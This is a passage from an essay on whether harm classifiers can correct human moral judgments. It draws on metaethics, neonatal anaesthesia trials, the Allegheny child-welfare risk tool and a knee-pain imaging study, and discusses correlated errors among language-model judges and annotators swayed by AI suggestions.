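According to expressivists, to call something bad is to express an attitude towards it, such as disapproval, more than to describe it. This would explain why people who agree on all the facts can still disagree, and why moral judgments usually influence what people do. Expressivists can account for slips, since an annotator can disapprove of something because they misread it. But if one annotator's attitude differs from the majority's, the size of the majority alone doesn't show who is mistaken. Simon Blackburn argued that an expressivist can also say "we might all be wrong", meaning that a better-informed, more consistent or more sympathetic version of our outlook would reject the verdict. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that if my verdict would survive every change I would count as an improvement, Blackburn's account seems to leave no way for me to be wrong, although other people could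 be. A verdict held after full reflection is close to this case.

Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie go furthest. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral judgments claim to report objective demands on how to act, and that no such demands exist. Every claim that an act is morally wrong is then false, however many people accept it. Mackie could point to the variety of moral codes, which seems easier to explain by differences in how people live than by differences in how well they perceive moral facts. On this view, a measurement cannot replace a false moral verdict with a true one of the same type, but it can still show whether patients became ill. A moderator can also correct an annotator who misapplies a platform's policy, much as a referee can enforce the rules of football without believing that they are objective demands.

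### Does measurement reach only the facts?

These disagreements suggest a general objection to the comparison with thermometry. Hospital records can show that patients became sicker, but not that being sicker is bad for them. The objection is that a classifier, however accurate, can correct only people's beliefs about consequences, and people must judge for themselves how good or bad those consequences are.

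The objection still allows important corrections, because many verdicts depend on beliefs about consequences. If people call a practice harmless because they think it has no lasting effects, evidence of lasting effects removes their reason. They can keep the verdict only by finding another reason or by saying that the effects don't matter.

Cornell realists also deny that the line between measurement and evaluation is so sharp. Boyd argues that better theories of human good can improve people's evaluations, as better scientific theories improve measurement. He suggests that goods such as health, friendship and control over one's life form a cluster, because in favourable conditions each tends to support the others. If researchers found that loneliness, which a community had regarded as a private sadness, steadily undermined health and people's control over their lives, the community would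 have a reason to count isolating someone as a serious harm. The measurements would have changed its evaluation, but only with the help of a theory about which things are good.

But if people's initial list of goods left out something important that had little effect on the others, studying the cluster might never reveal it. The goods might also fail to support each other. For example, medical treatment that protects someone's health may take away their control over their life, and the theory would then need some way to weigh health against control.

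A sceptic may still ask why anyone should care about Boyd's cluster. Railton discusses a character from David Hume, a clever cheat who can admit that his conduct is unjust and ask, "But what is that to me?" In Railton's view, the cheat fully understands what injustice is, since he can tell just institutions from unjust ones and uses the distinction in his calculations, but he does not want to be just. If Railton is right, whether an act harms someone is a separate question from whether a particular person has reason to avoid it. A harm classifier would then need only to identify harm correctly, just as a thermometer needs only to measure temperature correctly and does not have to make anyone want a warmer room.

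### Does harm have a single value, or even an order?

A bucket of water plausibly has only one temperature, as the principle of single value requires, but it is less clear that an act has only one level of harm. Boyd acknowledges that moral realism faces a challenge because some moral questions seem permanently unanswerable, which scientific questions rarely are. Railton thinks nobody can know in advance whether every moral judgment is either true or false.

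A message can hurt one reader and not another without contradiction, just as two rooms can have different temperatures. Combining different effects into one score is the harder problem.

*The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) examines a similar problem by imagining a "moralometer" that shows how good a person is overall. The device would work only if there were general facts about people's moral goodness, and if it picked out the right characteristics, weighted them correctly, and applied consistently to different people and groups.

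A flexible measure of morality asks judges how moral someone is and lets them decide what that means, while a fixed measure uses criteria and weights that researchers have chosen. Asking annotators whether a message is "harmful" without further instructions is a flexible measure, and applying a detailed written policy is closer to a fixed one. A weakness of flexible measures is that judges use different standards. In one example, Abigail is more compassionate and fair than Chien-Ho, but less pure and less respectful of authority. A judge who cares only about compassion and fairness will rate Abigail higher, but one who weighs all four qualities equally may prefer Chien-Ho.

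A fixed measure makes the standard clear but not necessarily correct. If researchers take their criteria from common opinion, they may build its mistakes into the measure. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that many societies once considered slavery acceptable. The same act may also differ in moral importance depending on who does it, as when a rich person and a poor person each give $10 to charity. And some questions may have no culture-independent answer, such as whether the age of consent should be 16, as in Cuba, or 18, as in Turkey.

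There may also be no fact about how much one good or evil counts against another. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask who is more moral, someone who kills a dog or someone who fails to prevent the deaths of two. They think there is often no single best weighting, but that rough comparisons are still possible. For example, Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King, even if Stalin had some virtues and King had some vices.

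Harm may have a partial order of this kind. Suppose each event has a score for pain and another for lost income, with higher numbers being worse:

| Event | Pain | Lost income | Total, equal weights | Total, pain counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 15 | 23 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

A is worst and D is least bad with any positive weights. But C is worse than B if the weights are equal, and B is worse than C if pain counts double. If no weighting is correct, there is no fact about which of the two is worse overall. A harm classifier that gives each event one number will still rank them, using the weights the classifier learned from its annotators. A measurement could correct someone who thought D was worse than A, or who got B's pain score wrong. It could not correct someone's ranking of B and C if they had scored both events correctly.

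Overall harm also differs from temperature in how it relates to the evidence. Mckilliam's argument for trusting thermometers treats temperature as a common cause of mercury expanding and things feeling hot. Sun and Schwitzgebel note that overall goodness might instead be a summary, like socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and other things. If overall harm is a summary of pain, lost income and so on, it doesn't cause them, and there is no reason to expect them to rise and fall together. An event can be painful without any loss of income. Agreement between independent methods would then be good evidence about each component, such as whether patients missed treatment, but could not reveal a correct total.

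Sun and Schwitzgebel find that narrower traits, such as honesty and compassion, are also difficult to measure, though less so than overall goodness. Narrower harms are likewise easier to measure than overall harm. People can be wrong about how many patients missed treatment or became ill, much as they can be wrong about the temperature of a room, even if there is no exact fact about how bad the new schedule was overall.

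## Have judgments of harm been corrected by independent measurement?

Until the late 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia and thought that this did the babies no harm. Much of the profession had shared this judgment for decades. Measurements of the babies' blood, which involved no harm classifier, helped to overturn it.

Two later cases do involve trained models. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model learned to predict which children a judge would remove from home, and researchers then compared its scores with hospital records. In the other case, researchers trained a model to read knee X-rays using patients' reports of pain instead of radiologists' grades.

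### Surgery on newborns

A common operation on premature babies closes the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally shuts by itself after birth. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a report from the 1980s which found that 77% of newborns having this operation received only a muscle relaxant, with or without nitrous oxide.

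A muscle relaxant stops a patient from moving but does not relieve pain. Tyler (1988), in *Pain in the Neonate*, explains that adding nitrous oxide to the relaxant, a combination known as the "Liverpool technique", relieves pain without producing complete anaesthesia. About half of adults who have surgery this way can later recall events during the operation. Because a paralysed baby cannot cry or pull away, the relaxant also kept surgeons from seeing behaviour that might have made them doubt the practice.

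Doctors had several reasons for thinking that newborns did not feel pain as adults do. *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988) traces one of them to early studies in which babies reacted to a pinprick with diffuse movements of the whole body, which looked like a reflex that did not involve the cortex. Other doctors argued that babies have no memories of pain with which to interpret it, or that their nerves lack much of the myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals.

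Many doctors were also afraid of the drugs. Halothane, a stronger anaesthetic, can weaken a newborn's heartbeat, and opioids can interfere with breathing. *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, concludes that clinicians who withheld pain relief cited such risks rather than evidence that babies felt nothing. *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988) reports a survey answered by 60 of the 66 members of the British and Irish specialists' association. Most believed that even newborns feel pain, but they were reluctant to prescribe pain relief. So the profession was less united about infant pain than people often suppose, and its members more widely shared the practical judgment that light anaesthesia was safer.

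*Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987) tested that judgment directly. All 16 premature babies in the trial needed the operation on the ductus arteriosus and received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Without random assignment, doctors who thought light anaesthesia safer might have given it to the sickest babies, who would have had more complications anyway.

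The babies without fentanyl had much larger rises in adrenaline and other stress hormones. Their urine showed more breakdown of muscle protein on the second and third days after surgery. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications, and according to Yuki and colleagues they needed more help with breathing. With eight babies in each group, the trial could not measure the difference in complications precisely, and its abstract states only that fentanyl "may be associated with an improved postoperative outcome". Two later trials, which Yuki and colleagues also describe, pointed the same way:

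| Trial | Babies | Anaesthesia compared | Difference with the stronger anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 16, all premature | Nitrous oxide, with or without fentanyl | Fewer circulatory and metabolic complications |
| 1988 | 36, of whom 9 premature | Nitrous oxide, with or without halothane | Fewer complications, such as stomach bleeding and irregular heartbeat |
| 1992 | Newborns having heart surgery | High-dose sufentanil, or light halothane with morphine | Fewer serious infections and fewer deaths |

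A doctor's opinion about whether babies feel pain cannot change the amount of adrenaline in a blood sample, so this evidence was independent of the old judgment. Doctors still had to decide which events to count as complications. But both sides agreed that infection and death were bad for the babies, so the trials could settle the argument about safety without anyone changing their values.

### Did the trials show that newborns feel pain?

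The hormones are weaker evidence of pain. In adults, stress hormones barely rise after a hernia repair but rise a lot after major bowel surgery. Yuki and colleagues report that the response in newborns also grows with the severity of the operation. Similarly, thermoscope readings matched touch in obvious cases. But adults having major bowel surgery are normally unconscious, so stress hormones can rise in a patient who feels nothing.

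Anand and Hickey therefore collected other kinds of evidence. They answered the argument about myelin by pointing out that adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Signals move more slowly in a newborn's nerves but have a shorter distance to travel. Connections between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, form between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation.

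Studies of circumcision gave some of the clearest results. Babies' heart rate and blood pressure rose during the procedure, but a local anaesthetic prevented this. In one randomised trial, 90% of circumcised babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies. A similar trial found no such changes in babies who received a local anaesthetic. These results are hard to explain if the reaction was only a brief reflex.

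Even so, Anand and Hickey wrote that their data did not show whether newborns experience pain as older children and adults do. They thought the measured evidence of harmful stress was enough to justify considering anaesthesia. They also appealed to a moral principle that doctors already applied to other patients, writing that "humane considerations should apply as forcefully" to babies as to anyone else in a similar situation.

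Researchers still cannot check their measures of infant pain against a baby's own account. *New techniques, new challenges* notes that they can only extrapolate from what older people report about similar procedures. This becomes a serious problem when two measures give conflicting results. *Improving the treatment of infant pain* uses the example of sugar solution, which nurses often give before a heel prick. A review of 74 studies with more than 7,000 babies suggests it works for short procedures. But in a blinded randomised trial, it changed neither the reflex that pulls the foot away nor the brain activity evoked by the prick. Perhaps the babies look calmer but hurt just as much, or perhaps the brain signal misses part of what makes pain unpleasant. Choosing between these explanations requires a theory of what each measure responds to, as it did when Regnault's thermometers gave different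 readings.

### What changed doctors' minds

According to Tyler, the 1987 trial led to a parliamentary investigation in Britain after an allegation that the researchers had experimented on helpless infants. Other doctors wrote to complain that the babies without fentanyl had received inadequate anaesthesia. The researchers replied that they had compared a widely accepted technique with an improvement on it. Both sides could be right, since a widely accepted technique can still be inadequate.

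*To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) gives equal credit for raising concern in the United States to Jill Lawson, who campaigned after her premature son Jeffrey had heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. The American Academy of Pediatrics published a statement on anaesthesia for newborns in 1987. According to *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, all the specialists surveyed in Britain and Ireland in 1996 agreed that newborns feel pain. The correction therefore depended on a parent's testimony as well as measurement, and on drugs and techniques that made it safer to act on the evidence.

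Doctors have not settled how much anaesthesia is best. *Anesthesia Practices for Preterm Infants*, a 2026 survey of Nordic hospitals, found that the highest fentanyl dose that anaesthetists reported for starting anaesthesia was ten times the lowest. Yuki and colleagues describe a trial in which 40 young children having heart surgery received one of five doses of fentanyl, from 2 to 150 micrograms per kilogram. Stress hormones rose at the lowest dose. A dose of 25 to 50 micrograms per kilogram was enough to prevent this, and the groups did not differ significantly in complications or time in intensive care. With an average of eight children per dose, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference, but its results are still a reason not to treat the hormone level as the harm itself.

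### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone phones Allegheny County to report that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that uses hundreds of items from county records (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). The score estimates harm only indirectly. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes it as an estimate of the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

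The training label is therefore a human decision, and the model can learn mistakes that judges and caseworkers share, such as seeing danger where there is only poverty. In 2020 Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, tested whether the scores also went with something that no judge had decided. They calculated scores for 47,305 children whom people had reported to the county between April 2010 and May 2016, and linked them to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. These are the numbers of children per 100 with each kind of hospital visit:

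| Reason for the visit | Highest 5% of scores | Lowest 50% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Self-harm or attempted suicide | 1.0 | 0.1 |

(One copy of the abstract gives these as rates per 1,000, but the reported margins of error fit rates per 100 in groups of this size.)

The reports all came before the county began using the tool, so the scores could not have influenced what screeners or doctors did. The researchers also looked at cancer, which child maltreatment should not cause, and found no link with the scores. If high-scoring children had been more likely to appear in this hospital's records whatever their condition, they should have had more cancer visits too.

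AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020), from the New Zealand university where Vaithianathan worked, quotes her as saying that the study settles a long debate about whether removal can stand in for harm. The study does show that the scores contain information about injury, but the two groups differ greatly in size. About 47 children in the top 5% had abuse injuries, which is 2.0% of roughly 2,365. The bottom half had about the same number, because it contained roughly 23,650 children and 0.2% of them were injured. A screener who dismissed every low-scoring report would therefore have missed about as many injured children as there were in the top 5%.

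The comparison also does not show that the tool corrected anyone's judgment. To show that, researchers would need to check whether the score or the screener was right more often on the reports where they disagreed. A tool that merely repeated the screeners' opinions could produce the same table if those opinions were fairly good.

### Race and the Allegheny scores

About 60% of the children in the study were Black, in a county where about one resident in eight is. Critics of the tool, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that its use of records from jails, juvenile probation and public health programmes penalizes families who have had more contact with the authorities. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the score with screeners' decisions. If the county had followed the score alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage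 points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap was 9 points when screeners made the decisions.

Supporters replied that screeners can overrule the score, as these figures confirm, and that the tool should be compared with the decisions people made before it existed. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the purpose of an evaluation the county had commissioned from a team at Stanford University. The team found that the county opened cases for Black and white children at more similar rates after the tool was introduced. Both findings can be true, because the first compares the score with the screeners who used it, while the second compares the county before and after it adopted the tool.

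Neither finding shows how large the gap ought to be, and it is unclear whether hospital records can. From those records, Vaithianathan concluded that the tool was especially sensitive to the risk facing white children and that the county might be protecting them too little.

An invented example shows why that result can be read in two ways. Suppose 4 in 100 children are injured in each of two groups, but judges remove 20 in 100 from group A and only 10 in 100 from group B. A model that predicts removal will score a typical child in A at 20%. If removal within each group rises in proportion to danger, a child in B needs twice the usual risk of injury to get the same score. Among children who score 20%, the injury rate is then 4 in 100 in group A and 8 in 100 in group B. One official could conclude that judges leave too many children in B in danger, and another that they take too many from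 A. The injury rates fit both conclusions, so choosing between them requires deciding how much danger justifies removing a child.

The county was still using the tool in May 2024, more than a year after the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining it. By 2026, researchers were also asking how much such scores affect decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and did not account for context, and they rarely changed their decision.

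That explanation might often be right, since a caseworker may know, for example, that a violent partner has moved out. But it can be given for any disagreement, so it could also protect a mistaken judgment, as Gmelin's explanation of the frozen barometer did. An agency could test the explanation by recording the reason for each override and later checking how the children fared.

### What hospital records miss

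Injury records can check human judgment only if that judgment does not also determine what gets recorded. A child appears in hospital data after an adult decides to seek treatment. Some parents who hurt a child avoid hospitals, while a family that a caseworker already visits may take a child in for a bruise that other families would treat at home. The cancer test does little to rule out such differences in who seeks treatment, because almost every family takes a child with cancer to hospital.

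A doctor then has to decide whether an injury came from abuse. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 admissions of children under five to English hospitals with a fracture or an injury to the head or neck. Of these, 8,337 (3.2%) had a code related to maltreatment. If doctors had recognized only half of the real cases, the true share would be 6.4%, and no one could tell from the codes alone. A doctor who knows about a family's history with child protection may also be quicker to suspect abuse. The same history raises the family's Allegheny score, so the score and the diagnosis could agree for a reason unrelated to how the child was hurt.

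*Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse* found that 70% of the children it studied had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment. This matters especially in Allegheny, where the tool covers the reports that the county may choose to dismiss. Many of those reports concern neglect, and a child who is hungry or often left alone may never be physically injured.

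Medical records can also make children look maltreated when they are not. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* tested models that used only bills sent to Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The models identified most maltreated children but also flagged many others. Some children with no record of maltreatment had diagnoses and treatment much like those of children with such a record.

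Some outcomes depend less on such choices. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, by Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, checked a similar model in New Zealand against records of deaths as well as injuries. A death is recorded whether or not a parent seeks treatment, though someone still has to decide what caused it. But deaths are rare and most harm to children is not fatal, so the most reliable records cover only a small part of what a harm classifier would need to measure.

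### Pain that radiologists did not see

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, usually on a five-point scale that two British doctors published in 1957. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the additional pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. Another is that the grade doesn't capture everything inside the knee that causes pain.

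In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and her colleagues published a test of these explanations in *Nature Medicine*. They used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study whose participants had also filled in a questionnaire about their pain. They trained a model to predict a patient's pain score from the X-ray, without using the radiologist's grade as the label. Then they calculated how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of the knee could account for:

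share explained = 1 − (gap among knees with the same severity) / (overall gap)

The radiologists' grades explained 9% of the gap, and the model's scores explained 43%. If the gap were 10 points on the questionnaire, a gap of 9.1 points would remain among patients with the same grade, but only 5.7 among patients with the same model score. The results were similar for patients with low incomes or less education.

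The radiologists and the model looked at the same kind of image, but the researchers trained the model on patients' reports of pain instead of radiologists' grades. A model that reproduced those grades perfectly would have explained only 9% of the gap, the same as the grades themselves. The model explained more of the gap when the researchers trained it on a racially and economically diverse group of patients. A model cannot easily learn the signs of damage that is rare among the patients it learns from.

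Patients' reports are human judgments too, but patients can feel their own knees, whereas a radiologist sees only a picture. This makes the case more like the sensory tests that measure a person's own response. The reports still have weaknesses. The patients volunteered for the study, and two people with the same pain may give it different numbers, just as raters with different comparisons in mind give different numbers to a prank. However, the model is given only the X-ray, which should not show whether one group merely used higher numbers for the same pain.

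Later research found a weakness in that argument, because an X-ray can reveal more about a patient than the state of their bones. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that models can identify a patient's self-reported race from several kinds of medical image, although experts cannot see how. A model that had learned to recognize race could use it to predict higher pain scores, and would then appear to explain the racial gap in pain without detecting any damage. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained models on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative itself to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. A knee X-ray does not show what someone drinks, so the models had probably used other information in the images, such as differences between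 clinics or X-ray machines.

These findings make it less certain that all of the 43% comes from damage in the knee, though they don't refute Pierson's result. Comparing patients of the same race at the same clinic would be a better test, because neither race nor the X-ray machine could then explain differences in their scores. An even better test would be to find the feature the model responds to and see whether treating it relieves the pain.

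### How far the corrections went

| | Newborn surgery | Allegheny tool | Knee pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier judgment | Light anaesthesia is safer for newborns | Which children a judge should remove | The visible damage does not explain the pain |
| Second source of evidence | Blood tests and complications | Hospital records | Patients' own reports |
| Where human decisions came back in | What counts as a complication | Who goes to hospital, and which injuries doctors call abuse | Who joins the study, and how they rate their pain |
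| Did it correct the judgment? | Yes, about safety | Not shown | Probably, in part |

The newborn trials produced the firmest correction, and they were the only one of the three cases in which researchers ran an experiment. Hospital records and pain reports describe people as they are, so another difference between those people could always explain the result. The trials were also easier to check, because a doctor who doubted them could give stronger anaesthesia to the next baby and see whether it recovered better. A caseworker who doubts a risk score seldom learns what would have happened to the child after the opposite decision.

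The model in the knee study contradicted experts, but it was trained on patients' reports, not radiologists' grades. A model trained on reports from people who received messages might likewise find harm in messages that annotators labeled harmless, but it would inherit any mistakes the recipients share.

All the evidence concerned injury, illness or pain. Doctors concluded that operating on newborns under light anaesthesia was wrong because they already believed that nobody should make a patient suffer or risk complications without good reason. In Allegheny, even a perfect record of injuries would leave out one of the main harms, because taking a child from their parents can also hurt the child.

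## What independent checks would a harm classifier need?

The trials on newborns overturned a medical judgment because doctors' opinions could not affect the results. A developer who suspects that a harm classifier has exposed a similar mistake also needs evidence that opinions can't affect. One test is unlikely to be enough, since it can detect one fault and miss another. For example, Regnault's comparisons ruled out mercury but could not have revealed an error common to all air thermometers. Each check in the table guards against a different mistake.

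| Check | In thermometry | For harm | Mistake it would rule out | Who does it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases as anchors | Melting ice and steam | Cases that nobody disputes | The score does not respond to harm | Developers, but usually with ordinary verdicts as anchors |
| Stability | Regnault's comparability | Retrain the model, then replace the annotators | The score depends on luck or on who labelled the cases | Researchers, mostly by rerunning or retraining models |
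| Evidence with different sources of error | Platinum and melted ice for very hot objects | Affected people's reports, health records, later behaviour | The model has copied the annotators' blind spot | A few medical and child-welfare researchers |
| A tested explanation of the judges' error | Adaptation of the skin, heat lost to metal | An experiment that makes the suspected error come and go | The judges are right and the model is wrong | Psychologists, for some biases in moral ratings |
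| Prediction of further effects | Samples of one material melt at one reading | Forecasts of outcomes that nobody used in training | The score follows something that only resembles harm | A few researchers, as in Allegheny County |
| A definition that does not mention verdicts | Thomson's absolute scale | A theory of what makes a life go worse | All the methods share one distortion | Philosophers have rival accounts, but no agreed scale |

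In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) writes that AI evaluation makes little use of metrology, the science of measurement, and calls the result "a sort of wild-west". Developers' most common checks require only more labels or more computing, while the others require someone to find out what happened to people.

### Clear cases and repeatable scores

Everyone agrees that breaking a child's arm is harmful and that lending someone a pencil is not, so a classifier that scores the two alike is useless. Developers should test whether such cases are reliable anchors before using them, just as experimenters put a thermoscope into melting ice many times to see whether it gave the same reading. Developers could ask people in several countries to label the cases, then ask again a few years later.

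Anchors at the two ends of a scale provide little information about the middle, where mercury and alcohol thermometers give different readings even if they match at both ends. Two classifiers could likewise match on the broken arm and the pencil but rank an insult and a missed appointment in opposite orders. Developers therefore also need anchors in the middle, such as two clinic schedules, when records show that one led to many more missed treatments than the other.

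The scores must also be repeatable. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that a language model used as a judge can give the same text different scores from one run to the next. If a classifier disagrees with its annotators about a text in one run and agrees with them about it in the next, the disagreement was due to chance.

Developers can run a harder test by retraining the model. Retraining from a different random starting point shows whether its classification of a disputed case depended on chance, and retraining on labels from new annotators shows whether it depended on who labeled the data. Even if the classification stays the same both times, every version of the model could be making the same mistake.

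### When agreement is evidence of a common cause

Agreement between measurements, as between mercury and touch, is valuable because it suggests that they respond to a single cause. The best candidate for that cause is whatever relates most simply and reliably to all the effects.

A calculation shows why the instruments should be unlike each other. Suppose three methods each say whether an event seriously harmed people, and each is right 80% of the time. A "yes" from one method is then four times as likely if the harm happened as if it did not (0.8/0.2). If all three say "yes" and their errors are unrelated, the ratios multiply:

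(0.8/0.2)³ = 64

Someone who started with even odds should now be about 98% sure. But if the second and third methods are copies of the first, the ratio stays at 4, and the same person should be only 80% sure.

Even different kinds of measures can agree for the wrong reason. In most online arguments, the messages that contain insults are also the ones that upset people, so a count of rude words would roughly agree with a survey of readers. The two would disagree if researchers included friends who insult each other affectionately and people who make polite threats, because the count does not measure distress. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when it holds across a wide range of cases and researchers report every measure they tried, rather than only those that matched.

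Different measures may also agree because they share a cause other than the event in question. Suppose interviews, medical records and absences from work all show that patients of one clinic are doing badly. The cause could be the clinic's new schedule or poverty in the area. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare the patients with similar people whose appointment times did not change.

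### Why ten models can count for three

Asking several models is much cheaper than interviewing patients. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much it is worth. They made ten judges from five language models by giving each model two sets of instructions. The judges picked the better of two chatbot replies, and a pick counted as an error if it contradicted a trusted label. Hossain and colleagues then estimated how many judges with unrelated errors would provide as much information:

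effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For the ten judges ρ was 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On a safety dataset they were equivalent to 2.9.

More capable models did worse by this measure. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right more than 90% of the time on the general dataset. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. On the safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%.

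Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven developers were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such question. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The average correlation was 0.39, and at that value the formula's result cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many models are added.

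Kohli's comparison figure for human raters was 5.8, which suggests that people's mistakes overlap much less. But Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people make could not count as an error. The comparison therefore can't show how often most people make the same mistake, which a developer would need to know about judgments of harm.

A majority vote among models can be wrong even when some of them are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models are more likely to share a wrong answer if they come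 from the same developer or are both accurate.

Retraining one model adds very little independent information. When Hossain and colleagues added a second copy of a judge, trained from a different random starting point, the effective number of independent judges rose by only 0.11. Adding less capable models helped more. On the safety dataset, six leading models counted as about 2.0 independent judges. Adding five smaller models raised this to 3.1 and the accuracy of the vote from 67% to 71%, because the smaller models made different mistakes.

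Ten harm classifiers trained on one set of labels would probably be worth even less, since they would share the annotators' mistakes as well as their own. The formula would not reveal this if the trusted labels came from the same annotators, because the annotators' mistakes would count as correct answers.

### When more than one label is reasonable

A classifier and a panel may disagree because of how the question was asked. A joke about a friend's cooking could reasonably count as harmful or harmless, depending on how the friend takes it, but annotators usually have to pick one label.

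Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what this does to tests of model judges. They distinguish a forced choice, in which a rater picks one label, from a response set, in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. Two invented messages show what a forced choice can hide:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
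| Raters who accept only "toxic" | 50% | 0% |
| Raters who accept only "not toxic" | 50% | 0% |
| Raters who accept either | 0% | 100% |
| "Toxic" votes in a forced choice | 50% | 50% |
| Raters whose response set includes "toxic" | 50% | 100% |

Two messages, A and B, can receive identical votes even though the raters of A disagree with each other and the raters of B have no strong view and choose at random. Guerdan and colleagues proved that nobody can recover from forced choices the response sets, meaning all the labels each rater considers reasonable, unless the instructions say what to do when several labels are reasonable. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable.

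They then tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The judge that best matched forced choices sometimes performed 30% worse than the judge chosen by response sets. In a task about toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second to last by forced choices, but Mistral Small ranked first by response sets.

The toxicity result depends on an assumption about response sets, which the researchers had to estimate because the dataset contained only forced choices. In one version of the analysis, they varied the share of people who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" but would also have accepted "toxic". Claude Sonnet 3.5 stayed ahead at 20%, but Mistral Small overtook it at 30%. Collecting response sets from the start would avoid this uncertainty.

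For a harm classifier, response sets would prevent some false discoveries. If most of a panel finds both "harmful" and "harmless" reasonable, a score of 0.9 contradicts few of them, and there may be nothing to correct. The filter's operator can then decide how to handle such cases. A children's website might block anything that a reasonable reader could call harmful, while a forum for comedians might not. But response sets are still human judgments, so if everyone overlooks a harm, nobody will include "harmful" in their set.

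### How a check stops being independent

Some companies have people review a model's labels instead of labelling from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of this on 410 annotators, most of whom labelled excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people read each excerpt and marked the themes that applied. Without help, the majority applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen for the same excerpts. When annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to 81–87%.

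The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 against the unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions, even though its own labels were the same in both tests. The assisted annotators' labels could therefore no longer serve as a separate check on GPT-4. The unassisted labels could, though they were not necessarily right, since the task leaves room for interpretation.

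Annotators may also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured ChatGPT use on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, only 1% of submissions involved it, and the rate did not rise in more than three years. 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other chatbots whose records the researchers did not have.

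Other sites may have a much bigger problem. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted answers. They suspected it in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a similar marketplace. They could not confirm this, and they looked at written answers, whereas labeling harm usually takes only a click.

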